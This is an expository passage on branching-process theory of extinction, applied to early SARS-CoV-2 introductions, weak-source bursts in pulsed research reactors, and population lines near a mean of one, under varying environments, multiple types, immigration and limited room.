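Each time a virus enters a new population, it starts a line of infections that may soon die out. *The molecular epidemiology of multiple zoonotic origins of SARS-CoV-2* estimates how often this happened with the virus that causes COVID-19 by simulating the first human infections. Of the simulated epidemics, 77.8% died out. The extinct ones caused an average of 2.06 infections and 0.10 hospital admissions, so real outbreaks of this kind could easily have gone unnoticed.

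The same study argues that two separate introductions from animals led to lasting human transmission. If 22.2% of introductions succeed, two successes take nine introductions on average, with a median of eight. The published estimate is also eight, with a range from 2 to 23. These extinctions are due to chance, because they occur before anyone had identified the virus and tried to control it. But they were simulated, so the 77.8% extinction rate depends on assumptions about transmission.

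Researchers trace a virus's introductions to an area by building a family tree from local and foreign genomes and looking for the points where the virus entered. *Genomic epidemiology of the Los Angeles COVID-19 outbreak* identified 145 introductions from 286 genomes in Los Angeles County. One led to a cluster of 58 genomes, and another 33 led to smaller clusters averaging three or four genomes. The remaining 111 each appeared in only one local genome.

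Those 111 make up 77% of the introductions, but the similarity to the simulated 77.8% is probably a coincidence. A single genome does not show that the virus stopped spreading. Suppose a laboratory sequences 5% of cases at random and an introduction causes ten infections. If the introduction appears in the sample at all, there is a 79% chance that it appears only once. Sampling also causes an error in the other direction, because introductions that died out quickly are the most likely to be missing from the sample.

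Other studies found similarly uneven outcomes. In Russia, *Genomic epidemiology of the early stages of the SARS-CoV-2 outbreak* traced the samples from March and April 2020 to at least 67 introductions, which produced at least nine domestic lineages. In Québec, *A small number of early introductions seeded widespread transmission of SARS-CoV-2* inferred about 615 introductions, most of which contributed little to the epidemic. A preliminary analysis with fewer genomes and an earlier cut-off found only 247, so the estimated number of introductions depends heavily on the sample.

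Researchers cannot tell from the genomes why a line ended. Some infected travellers would have infected nobody even without quarantine, while others may have infected nobody because of it. Control measures make extinction more common by lowering the mean number of people each patient infects.

One way to separate the two causes is to compare introductions before and after a measure takes effect. *Swiss public health measures associated with reduced SARS-CoV-2 transmission using genome data* examined how long introductions to Switzerland persisted, in relation to the border closure and the lockdown. The study used genomes from up to 5% of confirmed cases each week and, because the family tree was ambiguous, two alternative sets of introductions. Such a comparison can show that lines became less persistent under the measures, but not which lines would have survived without them. People may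 also have changed their behaviour for other reasons at the same time.

### Waiting times in research reactors

Pulsed research reactors produce short bursts of neutrons. When operators hold a reactor slightly above the critical threshold with only a weak source of neutrons, the burst comes after a random wait. Each source neutron, called an immigrant in branching-process theory, can start a chain of fissions, but most chains die out, and the burst occurs only when one does not.

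In the simplest version of the theory, source neutrons arrive at a constant average rate and all have the same small chance of starting a lasting chain. The waiting time for a lasting chain then has an exponential distribution, so about 14% of waits are more than twice the average and 5% are more than three times the average. Liu and She (2016), in *Theoretical Research of Weak Neutron Source Induced Bursts in Fast Neutron Reactor*, put the chance that a source neutron starts a lasting chain at about one in a thousand in experiments on the American reactor Godiva-II.

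Hansen's *Assembly of Fissionable Material in the Presence of a Weak Neutron Source* (1960) developed the early theory of these waits, which many researchers adopted. According to Liu and She, however, its predictions differ significantly from the waiting times measured on Godiva-II. They attribute the difference to the theory's assumption of a constant neutron source. Chains that die out leave behind atoms that release more neutrons later, and these delayed neutrons can start new chains, so a failed chain slightly raises the chance of a later burst. Liu and She calculate that the number of delayed neutrons can change several-fold during the wait, and their model fits the measurements well once it includes this effect.

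Wimett had earlier added adjustable parameters to Hansen's formula to correct it. Liu and She object that these have no clear physical meaning and that researchers can set them only after the experiment, so the formula cannot predict the result. Xiao (2011) had more success by simulating the neutrons that start lasting chains. The simulated waiting times agreed well with experiments on Godiva-I, Godiva-II and the Chinese reactor CFBR-II.

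Most of this evidence came from reactors relatively far above the threshold. Authier, Richard and Humbert (2014), in *Initiation of Persistent Fission Chains in the Fast Burst Reactor Caliban*, added measurements closer to it and compared them with simulations. They fitted the waiting times with a gamma distribution, which includes the exponential as a special case. A good fit describes the waiting times accurately but gives only indirect evidence about the chains that died out.

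### Direct tests and fitted models

Direct tests in worms and bacteria have supported the prediction that more founders make extinction less likely. The bacterial experiments are stronger evidence because they covered a much wider range of starting numbers and tested the formula as well as the direction of the effect. Experiments with worms and fungi directly confirmed that fitter founders die out less often.

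The numerical values have weaker support. Researchers estimated the bacterial success rates from the same kind of growth data the model was meant to explain, and adjusted some of the reactor formulas to match the measured waits. The virus simulations assumed a pattern of transmission, and Lotka calculated an extinction probability without observing any extinctions. The comparisons between two and five worms, or between fitter and less fit invaders, do not test the factor of 2 in Haldane's approximation. Testing it would require measuring a small fitness advantage and the variance in offspring number separately, then counting how many single founders leave lasting lines.

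## What happens just below, at and just above a mean of one

By the extinction theorem, a line is certain to die out whether its mean is 0.5, 0.999 or exactly 1. The theorem does not determine how long the line lasts or how many individuals it contains in total, both of which depend strongly on how close the mean is to one.

### Below one

The expected size of generation n, m^n, equals the proportion of lines still alive multiplied by their average size. In a subcritical population, the average size of the lines still alive normally approaches a fixed value. The proportion alive must then fall by a factor of m in each generation, so

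P(Z_n > 0) ≈ K m^n.

Here P(Z_n > 0) is the probability that a line lasts n generations, and K is the Kolmogorov constant. The average size of surviving lines approaches 1/K, a result that *On explicit form of the Kolmogorov constant* (2022) credits to Seneta.

In Xia's hornet example, where the mean is 0.7, K is about 0.47. After ten generations, 1.3% of the lines are still alive, about half of 0.7^10, and these lines average 2.1 queens. K is smaller when the mean is closer to one. With geometric offspring, K is 1 − m, so at a mean of 0.99 the surviving lines eventually average 100 members and the proportion alive is about a hundredth of m^n.

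Balister (2006), in the lecture notes *Branching Processes*, proves the Soviet mathematician Akiva Yaglom's stronger 1947 result that the whole distribution of sizes among surviving lines, not just its average, approaches a fixed limit. Once a hornet line has lasted a long time, its chance of dying out in the next generation therefore stays at 30%. This is also why a doomed population can look stable while it survives, as Braunsteins and colleagues found.

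Lyons and colleagues give the exact condition for K to be above zero, which is the Kesten–Stigum condition applied to shrinking populations. If the Kesten–Stigum sum is infinite, the distribution of sizes still converges, but the limit has an infinite mean and the proportion alive falls faster than m^n.

The expected total progeny is simpler, because it is the sum of the expected generation sizes:

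1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m).

The expected total is 10 at a mean of 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Balister also derives its variance, σ²/(1 − m)³, which grows much faster than the expected total as m approaches one. The table shows both for geometric offspring, along with the average number of generations until extinction.

| Mean | Expected total progeny | Standard deviation | Average generation of extinction |
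|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 41 | 3.0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,404 | 5.2 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 44,700 | 7.5 |

At a mean of 0.999, a line dies out within eight generations on average, yet the average total number of individuals is 1,000 because a few lines last very long. Roughly one line in a thousand lasts about a thousand generations and grows to several hundred members in a generation, so it contains hundreds of thousands of individuals in all. Most other lines end almost at once, half of them with the founder.

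Small changes in the mean therefore have large effects near the threshold. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.98 removes one offspring per hundred individuals but halves the expected total, from 100 to 50. The same reduction at a mean of 0.5 lowers the expected total from 2 to 1.96.

### At exactly one

When m is one, the expected size never changes, so it gives no clue to how fast lines die out. The generating function does. Write u_n for the probability that a line lasts n generations. Putting 1 − u_n in place of q_n in the equation q_{n+1} = f(q_n), and expanding f around 1 as for Haldane's approximation, gives

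u_{n+1} ≈ u_n − σ²u_n²/2.

The loss is proportional to the square of u_n, so it becomes very slow once few lines are left. Balister's next step is to take reciprocals, which turns this into steady growth:

1/u_{n+1} ≈ 1/u_n + σ²/2.

After many generations, 1/u_n is close to nσ²/2. Therefore

P(Z_n > 0) ≈ 2/(nσ²).

The expected size is one, so the lines still alive must have about nσ²/2 members on average.

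Suppose that the offspring variance σ² is 1 and the number of generations n is 100. About 2% of lines last this long, and those that do have about 50 members on average. The exact figures for Poisson offspring are 1.94% and 51.7. Of 1,000 founders, about 20 would still have descendants, with about 1,000 descendants in total.

Bienaymé's example of men with either two sons or none also has a variance of 1. He gave a figure of about five families in a hundred surviving after eleven or twelve centuries, or about 35 generations at three per century. Applying f repeatedly for 35 generations gives 4.9%, while the approximation formula gives 5.7%, so Bienaymé probably had a more accurate method than the formula.

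Kolmogorov published the formula for the survival probability in 1938. In 1947 Yaglom showed that the sizes of surviving populations are approximately exponentially distributed. Both assumed that the number of offspring has a finite third moment. According to Lyons and colleagues, Kesten, Ney and Spitzer showed in 1966 that a finite variance is enough.

Lyons and colleagues explain the figure nσ²/2 with the special tree from their work on the Kesten–Stigum condition, in which one chain of descent never ends:

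1. When m is one, each new member of the chain has σ² brothers and sisters on average, because large families are over-represented in the chain.
2. The brothers and sisters start ordinary critical lines, whose expected size stays the same. Generation n therefore contains one member of the chain and, on average, nσ² other individuals.
3. Draw the tree with the children of each family in random order from left to right. On average, half of the other individuals are to the left of the chain and half to the right.
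4. Now keep only the trees in which nobody in generation n is to the left of the chain. The first n generations of these trees have the same probabilities as an ordinary line that has lasted n generations. The individuals on the right remain, and there are about nσ²/2 of them.

Survival declines so slowly that the average time to extinction is infinite, even though every line dies out and, with Poisson offspring, more than half are extinct by generation 2. The average is the sum, over all n from 0 upward, of the probability that a line is still alive at generation n. For large n this probability is proportional to 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

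This argument requires a finite variance, and Balister constructs a critical distribution whose variance is infinite. An individual has 4 offspring with probability 1/8, 16 with probability 1/64, 64 with probability 1/512, and so on; otherwise it has none. The mean is one, but six out of seven individuals are childless. The chance of lasting n generations is at most 32/n², or 0.3% for n = 100, and the average time to extinction is finite. Critical lines with extremely uneven reproduction can therefore die out much sooner than they would under Kolmogorov's formula with a variance of 1.

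Variation in conditions between places seems to matter less. In *Branching random walk in random environment* (2026), particles move among sites with different offspring distributions. In the critical case, the population's chance of surviving n generations is still of order 1/n.

### The distribution of total progeny

An exact formula gives the probability of every possible total. If X_1, X_2, … are independent offspring numbers, then

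P(total progeny = k) = (1/k) × P(X_1 + X_2 + … + X_k = k − 1).

*Random subgraphs of the 2D Hamming graph* (2008) calls this the Otter–Dwass formula. Otter found it for one founder, and Dwass extended it to r founders, which changes the right-hand side to (r/k) × P(X_1 + … + X_k = k − r).

The formula can be derived using a waiting list that starts with only the founder's name. Each step removes one name and adds the names of that individual's offspring. The family line has k members in total if the list first becomes empty at step k. This requires the k individuals to have k − 1 offspring between them, since everyone except the founder is somebody's child.

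The list must also not become empty any earlier. Any sequence of k offspring numbers that add up to k − 1 can be put into k arrangements by moving numbers from the front to the back one at a time. Exactly one of these keeps the list from emptying too soon. All k are equally likely, which gives the factor 1/k. For k = 3, the arrangement that works is 2, 0, 0, which describes a founder with two childless offspring. The arrangements 0, 2, 0 and 0, 0, 2 fail because a childless founder ends the line at the first step.

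In the running example, three individuals leave two offspring in total with probability 9/64, so a line has exactly three members with probability a third of that, 3/64. Adding the probabilities of the only two possible trees gives the same result. A founder has two childless offspring with probability 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 2/64, and one child and one childless grandchild with probability 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64.

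For Poisson offspring, the sum of k offspring numbers is also Poisson, with mean mk. The formula then becomes

P(total progeny = k) = e^(−mk) (mk)^(k−1) / k!

for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is the Borel distribution, which takes its name from the French mathematician Émile Borel. It also describes how many customers a server deals with before a queue empties, if customers arrive at random and each takes the same time to serve. The customers who arrive while somebody is being served count as that person's offspring.

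At a mean of one, the Borel distribution gives a 37% chance that the founder is the only member of the line and a 66% chance that the total is at most five. Very large totals are nevertheless far more common than these figures suggest. *A branching process with coalescence to model random phylogenetic networks* (2022) derives the general result from the Otter–Dwass formula. If the variance is finite and family sizes are not all multiples of some number above one, then for large k

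P(total progeny = k) ≈ 1/(√(2πσ²) k^(3/2)).

Adding up these probabilities gives a probability of about √(2/(πσ²k)) that the total exceeds k. With a variance of 1, this is 8% for k = 100, 0.8% for k = 10,000 and 0.08% for k = 1,000,000. Multiplying k by 100 makes the probability only ten times smaller, so larger and larger totals add more and more to the average. The expected total progeny is therefore infinite, although every actual total is finite.

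The average total size of simulated critical lines therefore never settles. It may seem stable for thousands of runs and then jump when one very large line appears. If the offspring variance is infinite, the expected total is still infinite, although large totals can be rarer. *Heavy-tailed critical Galton–Watson processes with immigration* (2025) derives the probabilities of large totals for a broad class of these offspring distributions.

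### Comparing 0.999 with 1.001

A line with a mean of 0.999 offspring per individual is certain to die out, but raising the mean to 1.001, which adds two offspring per thousand individuals, gives it a chance of surviving for ever. The table shows lines with Poisson-distributed offspring numbers and means below, at and above one.

| Generation | Expected size, m = 0.999 | Expected size, m = 1.001 | Still alive, m = 0.999 | Still alive, m = 1 | Still alive, m = 1.001 |
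|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 15.7% | 15.8% | 15.9% |
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.84% | 1.94% | 2.04% |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 0.12% | 0.20% | 0.32% |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 22,000 | 0.000009% | 0.02% | 0.20% |

For the first hundred generations, the populations with means of 0.999, 1 and 1.001 are almost the same, and about 98% of the lines die out in each. By generation 1,000 they differ noticeably, but none is flourishing. Growth and decline differ dramatically only after several thousand generations. Even then, only the 0.2% of lines that survive at 1.001 grow, and they average about 11 million members in generation 10,000. The other 99.8% die out, as do all the lines at 0.999.

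Processes with means just below and just above one become clearly different after about 1/|m − 1| generations, which is 1,000 generations when m is 0.999 or 1.001. For expected sizes, this follows from the approximation m^n ≈ e^(n(m−1)). The expected size stays within a factor of about e, or 2.7, of its starting value until n reaches 1/|m − 1|, when the exponent is 1 or −1.

The chance of survival follows the same rule. When the mean is not exactly one, the equation for u_n has an extra term:

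u_{n+1} ≈ u_n + (m − 1)u_n − σ²u_n²/2.

As long as u_n is close to its critical value, 2/(nσ²), the last term is about u_n/n. This means that about 1/n of the surviving lines die out by chance in generation n, while the difference between the mean and one changes their number by a fraction of only |m − 1|. At a mean of 1.001, these fractions are 10% and 0.1% in generation 10, and they become equal in generation 1,000.

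Garcia-Millan, Font-Clos and Corral (2014), in *Finite-size scaling of survival probability in branching processes*, combine the three regimes in a single formula. Let y = n(m − 1). When n is large and m is close to one,

P(Z_n > 0) ≈ (1/(nσ²)) × 2y e^y/(e^y − 1).

At y = 0 the second factor takes its limiting value of 2, which gives Kolmogorov's result. For large positive y, the formula approaches Haldane's approximation, 2(m − 1)/σ², and for large negative y its value falls exponentially. With n = 1,000 and a variance of 1, the formula gives 0.12% for a mean of 0.999 and 0.32% for a mean of 1.001, in agreement with the table. The formula depends on the offspring distribution only through its mean and variance.

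Garcia-Millan and colleagues compared the formula with simulations of geometric, binomial and Poisson offspring, and the results fell on the same curve. They used 1,000 runs for each estimate, which is few when only two or three lines in a thousand survive. Corral, Garcia-Millan and Font-Clos (2016) later gave stronger evidence in *Exact derivation of a finite-size-scaling law and corrections to scaling*. They derived the formula from the exact survival probability for geometric offspring and calculated its error. At 1,000 generations, the error is at most about 5% for means between 0.99 and 1.05.

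The sizes of surviving lines also change gradually across the threshold. In *Exponential approximation for the nearly critical Galton-Watson process*, Peköz and Röllin (2010) credit Fahady, Quine and Vere-Jones with showing in 1971 that these sizes are still roughly exponential when the mean is close to one. They added explicit limits on the error, but these are too loose to be useful here. For Poisson offspring with a mean of 1.001 and n = 1,000, the limit is between 6 and 7, on a measure of distance that cannot exceed 2 for the distributions they compare. The approximation is probably much better than that. With geometric offspring, the survivors' sizes follow a geometric distribution exactly, which is very close to an exponential when its average is in the hundreds.

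The difference between means of 0.999 and 1.001 can be detected sooner in a large population. With a million founders, the expected populations after 100 generations are 905,000 and 1,105,000, each with a standard deviation of only about 10,000. By the standard-error formula for estimating m, a record of four million parents would put a mean of 1.001 two standard errors above one, even if all the parents belonged to the same generation. But however large the sample, the expected population at either mean still takes about 1,000 generations to change by a factor of e.

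### Which quantities jump at one

The probability of surviving for ever is zero up to a mean of one and then rises continuously. At one, the slope of its graph changes abruptly from zero to 2/σ². Physicists call this a continuous phase transition, and Corral and colleagues compare it with a magnet that gradually loses its magnetisation as it warms to a critical temperature.

Other quantities behave differently when the number of generations has no limit. The table assumes a finite variance.

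| Quantity | Mean just below one | Mean exactly one | Mean just above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of the expected size | 0 | 1 | Infinite |
| Probability of surviving for ever | 0 | 0 | About 2(m − 1)/σ² |
| Expected total progeny, all lines | 1/(1 − m) | Infinite | Infinite |
| Expected total progeny, lines that die out | 1/(1 − m) | Infinite | About 1/(m − 1) |
| Long-run growth rate of the expected size, ln m | Slightly negative | 0 | Slightly positive |

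Only the limit of the expected population size jumps, from 0 when the mean is below one to 1 when it equals one and infinity when it is above one. The expected total progeny grows without bound as the mean approaches one from below, and the growth rate passes smoothly through zero.

Lines that die out have an expected total of about 1,000 individuals whether the population's mean is 0.999 or 1.001. This is because the lines that die out in a population with a mean of 1.001 have a mean of about 0.999 offspring per individual. Extinct lines are therefore largest, on average, when the population's mean is closest to one.

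If the offspring distribution changes smoothly as its mean passes through one, so do the expected size, the variance and the chance of survival at any fixed generation, because each comes from a fixed number of additions and multiplications. The same is true of the total progeny up to that generation. Even with no limit on the number of generations, the chance that a line with Poisson offspring ever exceeds 10,000 members in total rises only from 0.70% at a mean of 0.999 to 0.80% at one and 0.90% at 1.001.

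The changes become steeper over more generations. Raising the mean from 0.999 to 1.001 multiplies the expected size by 1.02 after 10 generations, by 7.4 after 1,000 and by nearly 500 million after 10,000. For a process that runs for n generations, the threshold is in effect a band about 1/n wide on either side of one. Means of 0.95 and 1.05 give expected sizes of 0.36 and 2.65 after 20 generations, almost the same as means of 0.999 and 1.001 give after 1,000 generations.

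## What changes when the four assumptions fail

The growth formula m^n and the extinction theorem rely on four assumptions: individuals come in whole numbers, they reproduce independently, they all share one offspring distribution that never changes, and nobody arrives from outside. Most real populations violate at least one of these assumptions, and which result fails depends on which assumption is violated.

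| What fails | Result that no longer holds | What replaces it | Small case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The offspring distribution changes over time | The expected size is m^n | The product of the successive means | Means of 1.5, 1.35, 1.215, …: growth to about 2.7, then extinction |
| Random conditions affect everybody at once | A line can survive if the average mean is above one | The average of ln m must be above zero | A mean of 2 or 0.4 on a coin toss: average 1.2, but certain extinction |
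| Founders share those conditions | k founders die out with probability q^k | The average of Q^k, where Q is one line's risk in given conditions | Ten founders and a possible frost: a risk of 10%, not 0.25% |
| Individuals are of several types | A single mean sets the threshold | The largest eigenvalue of a matrix of means | 0.6 offspring within each type and 0.5 across: 1.1 |
| Newcomers arrive | An extinct population stays extinct | If m is below one, an average size of arrivals/(1 − m) | m = 0.9 and 10 arrivals per generation: 100 |
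| Room is limited | Surviving lines grow without limit | A plateau, then certain extinction | A plateau of 20 that lasts millions of generations |
| The population is a smooth quantity | Extinction is possible | A minimum size that the modeller chooses | 1,000 units shrinking by 10% per generation: below 1 after 66 generations, but never 0 |

### A mean that changes over time

The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1949 that the offspring distribution could differ between generations, as Molina, Mota and Ramos recount in *Contributions to the Class of Branching Processes in Varying Environments* (2015). If m_1 is the founder's mean, m_2 the mean of the founder's offspring, and so on, the expected size is

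E[Z_n] = m_1 × m_2 × … × m_n.

Suppose the founder has a mean of 1.5 offspring and each generation's mean is 0.9 times the one before. The first five means are 1.5, 1.35, 1.215, 1.094 and 0.984, so the expected size rises to 2.69 in generation 4 and then falls. It is 0.50 in generation 10 and 0.007 in generation 15. With Poisson offspring, 55% of lines are alive in generation 4 and 19% in generation 10. Every line eventually dies out, having had about 20 members on average, although the process was supercritical for its first four rounds of reproduction.

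The order of the generation means affects a line's chance of survival but not its expected size. With Poisson offspring, a mean of 2 followed by a mean of 0.5 leaves 54% of lines alive after two generations. The opposite order leaves only 35% alive, because a generation with a low mean is more likely to end a line that has a single member.

A mean that stays above one in every generation is not always enough for survival. For Poisson offspring and many other distributions, a criterion that Molina and colleagues credit to Agresti makes extinction certain exactly when the sum

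1/E[Z_1] + 1/E[Z_2] + 1/E[Z_3] + …

is infinite. Chance losses matter less in a large population, so the expected size has to grow fast enough for the remaining risks to have a finite sum. If the means are 1 + 1/n, that is 2, 1.5, 1.33 and so on, the expected size in generation n is n + 1. The sum is then infinite and every line dies out, even though the expected size grows for ever. Extinction is extremely slow, however. A formula by Kersting (2017), in *A unifying approach to branching processes in varying environment*, implies that about 14% of lines are still alive after a million generations.

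If the means are 1 + 2/n instead, the expected size grows roughly as n²/2 and the sum is finite. With Poisson offspring, the chance of surviving for ever is then at least 1/2, by Agresti's bounds. But Kersting gives an example with the same means in which extinction is certain. In round n, an individual leaves n + 2 offspring with probability 1/n and otherwise none, so reproduction becomes more and more uneven. So when conditions change over time, the means alone don't always determine whether extinction is certain.

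A population can settle at a constant size if the offspring distribution changes from round to round. In another of Kersting's examples, an individual in round n leaves no offspring with probability 1/(2n²), two with the same probability, and otherwise exactly one. The mean is always one, which would normally make extinction certain. Here the founder leaves two offspring with probability 1/2. Each of these has a 1/2 chance of starting a line in which every individual leaves exactly one offspring. The population therefore has at least a 1/8 chance of reaching two members and staying at that size forever.

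### Random conditions that everybody shares

Suppose a coin toss sets the mean number of offspring for the whole population in each generation, at 2 if conditions are good and 0.4 if they are bad. The average mean is 1.2, so the expected size after 100 generations is 1.2^100, or about 83 million. But a good and a bad generation together multiply the expected size by only 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so a history with 50 of each has an expected size of 0.8^50, or about 0.00001.

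Because the means multiply, their logarithms add up, and the long-run result depends on the average logarithm:

(ln 2 + ln 0.4)/2 ≈ −0.11.

Smith and Wilkinson (1969), in *On Branching Processes in Random Environments*, proved that extinction is certain if this average is zero or negative. In the example, a good generation would need a mean above 2.5 to make up for a bad one.

The expected size of 83 million comes almost entirely from histories with around 83 good generations in 100. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives 83 or more heads less than once in 100 billion attempts. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito found the same contrast in their simulations in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* (2025), where the average size could grow exponentially while nearly every population died out.

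An average logarithm above zero makes survival possible only if the average of ln(1/(1 − p_0)) is also finite, where p_0 is the share of childless individuals in a generation. *Branching Random Walks in Space-Time Random Environment* (Comets and Yoshida, 2009) states this condition alongside the ordinary theorem. The condition excludes cases in which almost everyone in some generations is childless and a few enormous families keep up the mean.

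Good and bad generations may also come in runs. Morand (2024) explains in *Galton-Watson processes in dynamical environments* that Athreya and Karlin extended the result to conditions that depend on earlier ones, provided that the long-run pattern of conditions is stable. Morand's model replaces chance with a fixed rule for how conditions change, and the starting point can then determine the outcome. In one example, the mean stays above one forever from one starting point, but extinction is certain from almost all others.

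All this applies only if individuals share the coin toss. If each individual tosses its own coin, the process is an ordinary Galton–Watson process with a mean of 1.2, and with Poisson offspring 22% of lines survive forever. Many populations fall between these two cases, because neighbours share conditions that distant relatives do not. Comets and Yoshida studied particles that wander over a grid where every site has its own random conditions at each step. They showed that the chance of survival is no lower than when all individuals share the same conditions and no higher than when each has its own.

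Spreading out can therefore save a population. Suppose there are two patches, each with a separate coin toss to decide whether its mean is 2 or 0.4, and every newborn settles in one of them at random. The population's mean is then 2 with probability 1/4, 1.2 with probability 1/2 and 0.4 with probability 1/4. The average logarithm is about 0.035, so survival is possible, although the population would die out in either patch alone. *The inflationary effects of environmental fluctuations ensure the persistence of sink meta-populations* reports a similar result from an experiment with the single-celled *Paramecium aurelia*. Linked populations lasted for many generations in randomly varying conditions, although each would have died out on its own.

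If one coin toss decided the fate of both patches, spreading out would achieve nothing. In the insect model of *Source-Sink Colonization as a Possible Strategy of Insects Living in Temporary Habitats*, having more dispersers may not save a population when a drought or other disturbance hits all its temporary habitats at once. A mixture of good temporary habitats and poor permanent ones helps more than the same number of habitats that are all good but temporary.

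### Founders with a common fate

Shared conditions also break the founder rule, q^k. Suppose that a frost kills the whole first generation with probability 0.1, and that otherwise each founder's line dies out independently with probability 0.5. One founder's risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. For ten founders, the rule would give 0.55^10, or 0.25%. The true risk is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^10 ≈ 0.101,

because extra founders offer no protection against the frost.

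Once the conditions are known, the founders' lines die out independently of each other. If one line dies out with probability Q under a given history of conditions, all k lines die out with probability Q^k, and the overall risk is the average of Q^k over all histories. This average is at least q^k, where q is the average of Q. In the frost example, Q is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0.5 with probability 0.9.

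Even without a frost that kills everybody, the risk of extinction may fall slowly as founders are added. According to *The asymptotic behaviour of extinction probability in the Smith–Wilkinson branching process* (1993), if conditions are sometimes subcritical, the risk for a large number of founders k falls roughly as 1/k^θ, where θ is a positive constant that depends on the process. If θ is 1, cutting the risk from 10% to 0.1% takes a hundred times as many founders, compared with three times as many if the founders were independent.

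Okabe and colleagues simulated populations with 100 founders and Poisson offspring numbers. The mean number of offspring per individual was 0.76 in about a third of generations and 1.16 in the rest. About 75% of the populations lasted 100 generations, whereas the founder rule predicts more than 99%.

They also showed that the average logarithm does not fully determine the chance of surviving to a given date. A population whose mean offspring number is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.2 in each generation has the same average logarithm as one whose mean is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.75. Both must eventually die out, but the first was more likely to be alive after 15 generations because it can grow during a run of good generations, while the second is expected to shrink in every generation.

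Conservation biologists see the opposite danger in the rare desert plant *Astragalus holmgreniorum*, whose good and bad years differ enormously. *Life‐history strategy and extinction risk in the warm desert perennial spring ephemeral* models a population that grows by about 9% a year on average but still has a 47% chance of falling below 200 plants, the model's threshold for extinction, within 50 years. The risk is high because a few bad years in a row can stop the population from replenishing its seeds in the soil.

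### Several types of individual

When individuals differ in a way that affects their offspring, each type needs its own row of means. Suppose there are two types, A and B:

| Parent | Mean offspring of type A | Mean offspring of type B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 |

If each type produced only its own kind, with a mean of 0.6 offspring, both would die out. Together they can survive because each also produces a mean of 0.5 offspring of the other type. Starting from one individual of type A, the expected numbers of A and B are 0.6 and 0.5 in the first generation, 0.61 and 0.60 in the second, and 0.666 and 0.665 in the third. The expected total grows by 10% per generation, and the expected numbers of the two types become nearly equal.

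This factor of 1.1 is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of means. For an eigenvalue, there is a mixture of types that reproduction multiplies by that factor without changing its proportions. If every type can eventually give rise to every other, the largest eigenvalue replaces m in the extinction theorem. For two types it is

(m_AA + m_BB)/2 + √(((m_AA − m_BB)/2)² + m_AB m_BA),

where m_AB is the mean number of type B offspring of a type A parent, and so on.

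Averaging the totals for the two types can give the wrong answer. If A instead leaves 0.9 offspring of type B, and B leaves only 0.1 of type A, the totals become 1.5 for A and 0.7 for B. These still average 1.1, but the largest eigenvalue is 0.6 + √0.09 = 0.9, so extinction is certain. The population settles into a mixture with three times as many B as A, where the average is (1.5 + 3 × 0.7)/4 = 0.9.

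Each type has its own extinction probability, and finding these probabilities requires solving a system of equations, one per type. Suppose that offspring numbers are Poisson, that an A leaves on average 0.6 offspring of type A and 1 of type B, and that a B leaves 0.25 of type A and 0.6 of type B. The eigenvalue is again 1.1, but a line survives with probability 23% if its founder is an A and 12% if it is a B.

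Types can also stand for places. *Global stability of an age-structured population model on several temporally variable patches* shows that a population that would die out in any single patch can persist if individuals move between patches in a suitable way. In its example, migratory birds cannot find enough resources to reproduce well in one habitat, and too many die in winter in the other.

### Immigration

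With immigration, zero is no longer final, because newcomers can restart an empty population. If an average of a newcomers arrive in each generation, the expected size follows

E[Z_{n+1}] = m E[Z_n] + a.

When m is below one, the expected size approaches a/(1 − m), the level at which births and arrivals together replace the current generation. With m = 0.9 and an average of 10 arrivals per generation, this level is 100. A population that starts empty has an expected size of 52 after 7 generations and 90 after 22. The actual size eventually fluctuates around 100, with a standard deviation of about 23 if both offspring and arrivals are Poisson.

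Total progeny gives the same figure. With a mean of 0.9 offspring, each newcomer starts a line with 10 members on average, and 10 lines start in every generation. At any time the population consists, on average, of 10 new arrivals, 9 children of the previous generation's arrivals, 8.1 grandchildren of the arrivals one generation earlier, and so on, which adds up to 100.

So 90% of the population was born locally, even though it would die out without newcomers. Anyone who estimates m by dividing each generation's size by the previous one's, without separating arrivals from births, will get about 1 instead of 0.9. Ecologists call such a population a sink. *Male emergence schedule and dispersal behaviour are modified by mate availability* describes a possible case in the orange-tip butterfly. Males that emerge too late to compete in a dense population may leave it and help a sparse one persist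 by mating with females that would otherwise have no partner.

A population with few arrivals is empty most of the time. For example, if arrivals are Poisson with an average of 0.1 per generation and offspring are geometric with a mean of 0.9, the average population size is one, but the population has no members in about 74% of generations. When the mean number of offspring is exactly one, the expected size grows each generation by the average number of arrivals. When the mean is above one, repeated arrivals make it certain that some line will eventually last, just as a pulsed reactor eventually produces a burst.

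### Limited room

Crowding makes each individual's reproduction depend on the other individuals. *Linking Population-Size-Dependent and Controlled Branching Processes* (2023) describes models in which the mean number of offspring per individual, m(z), depends on the current population size z, so the expected size of the next generation is z × m(z). Such a model has a carrying capacity K if the population tends to grow below K and shrink above it.

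*On the Establishment, Persistence, and Inevitable Extinction of Populations* (2014) gives a simple case. In a population of size z, an individual splits into two with probability K/(K + z), and in the Galton–Watson version it otherwise dies. The mean number of offspring is therefore 2K/(K + z), which is nearly 2 when the population is small and exactly 1 when z = K. With K = 100, a population of 50 is expected to grow to 67 in the next generation, and a population of 200 is expected to shrink to 133. Without random variation, a single founder's line would reach 91 members after ten generations, compared with 1,024 under steady doubling.

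The plateau is certain to end in extinction. When the population has size z, the chance that every individual dies without splitting is (z/(K + z))^z, which is tiny near K but never zero. This risk does not fade over time as it does in a growing population, because the population keeps returning to sizes near K or below. *Populations in environments with a soft carrying capacity are eventually extinct* (2020) extends the result to populations that can temporarily exceed their capacity.

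How long extinction takes is easiest to calculate when births and deaths happen one at a time. Suppose that each individual gives birth at an average rate of one per unit of time and dies at a rate of z/K, so that births and deaths balance at z = K. Starting from one individual, the average time to extinction is

K + K²/(2 × 2!) + K³/(3 × 3!) + …

| Carrying capacity K | Average time to extinction |
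|---|---|
| 10 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 26 million |
| 50 | 10^20 |
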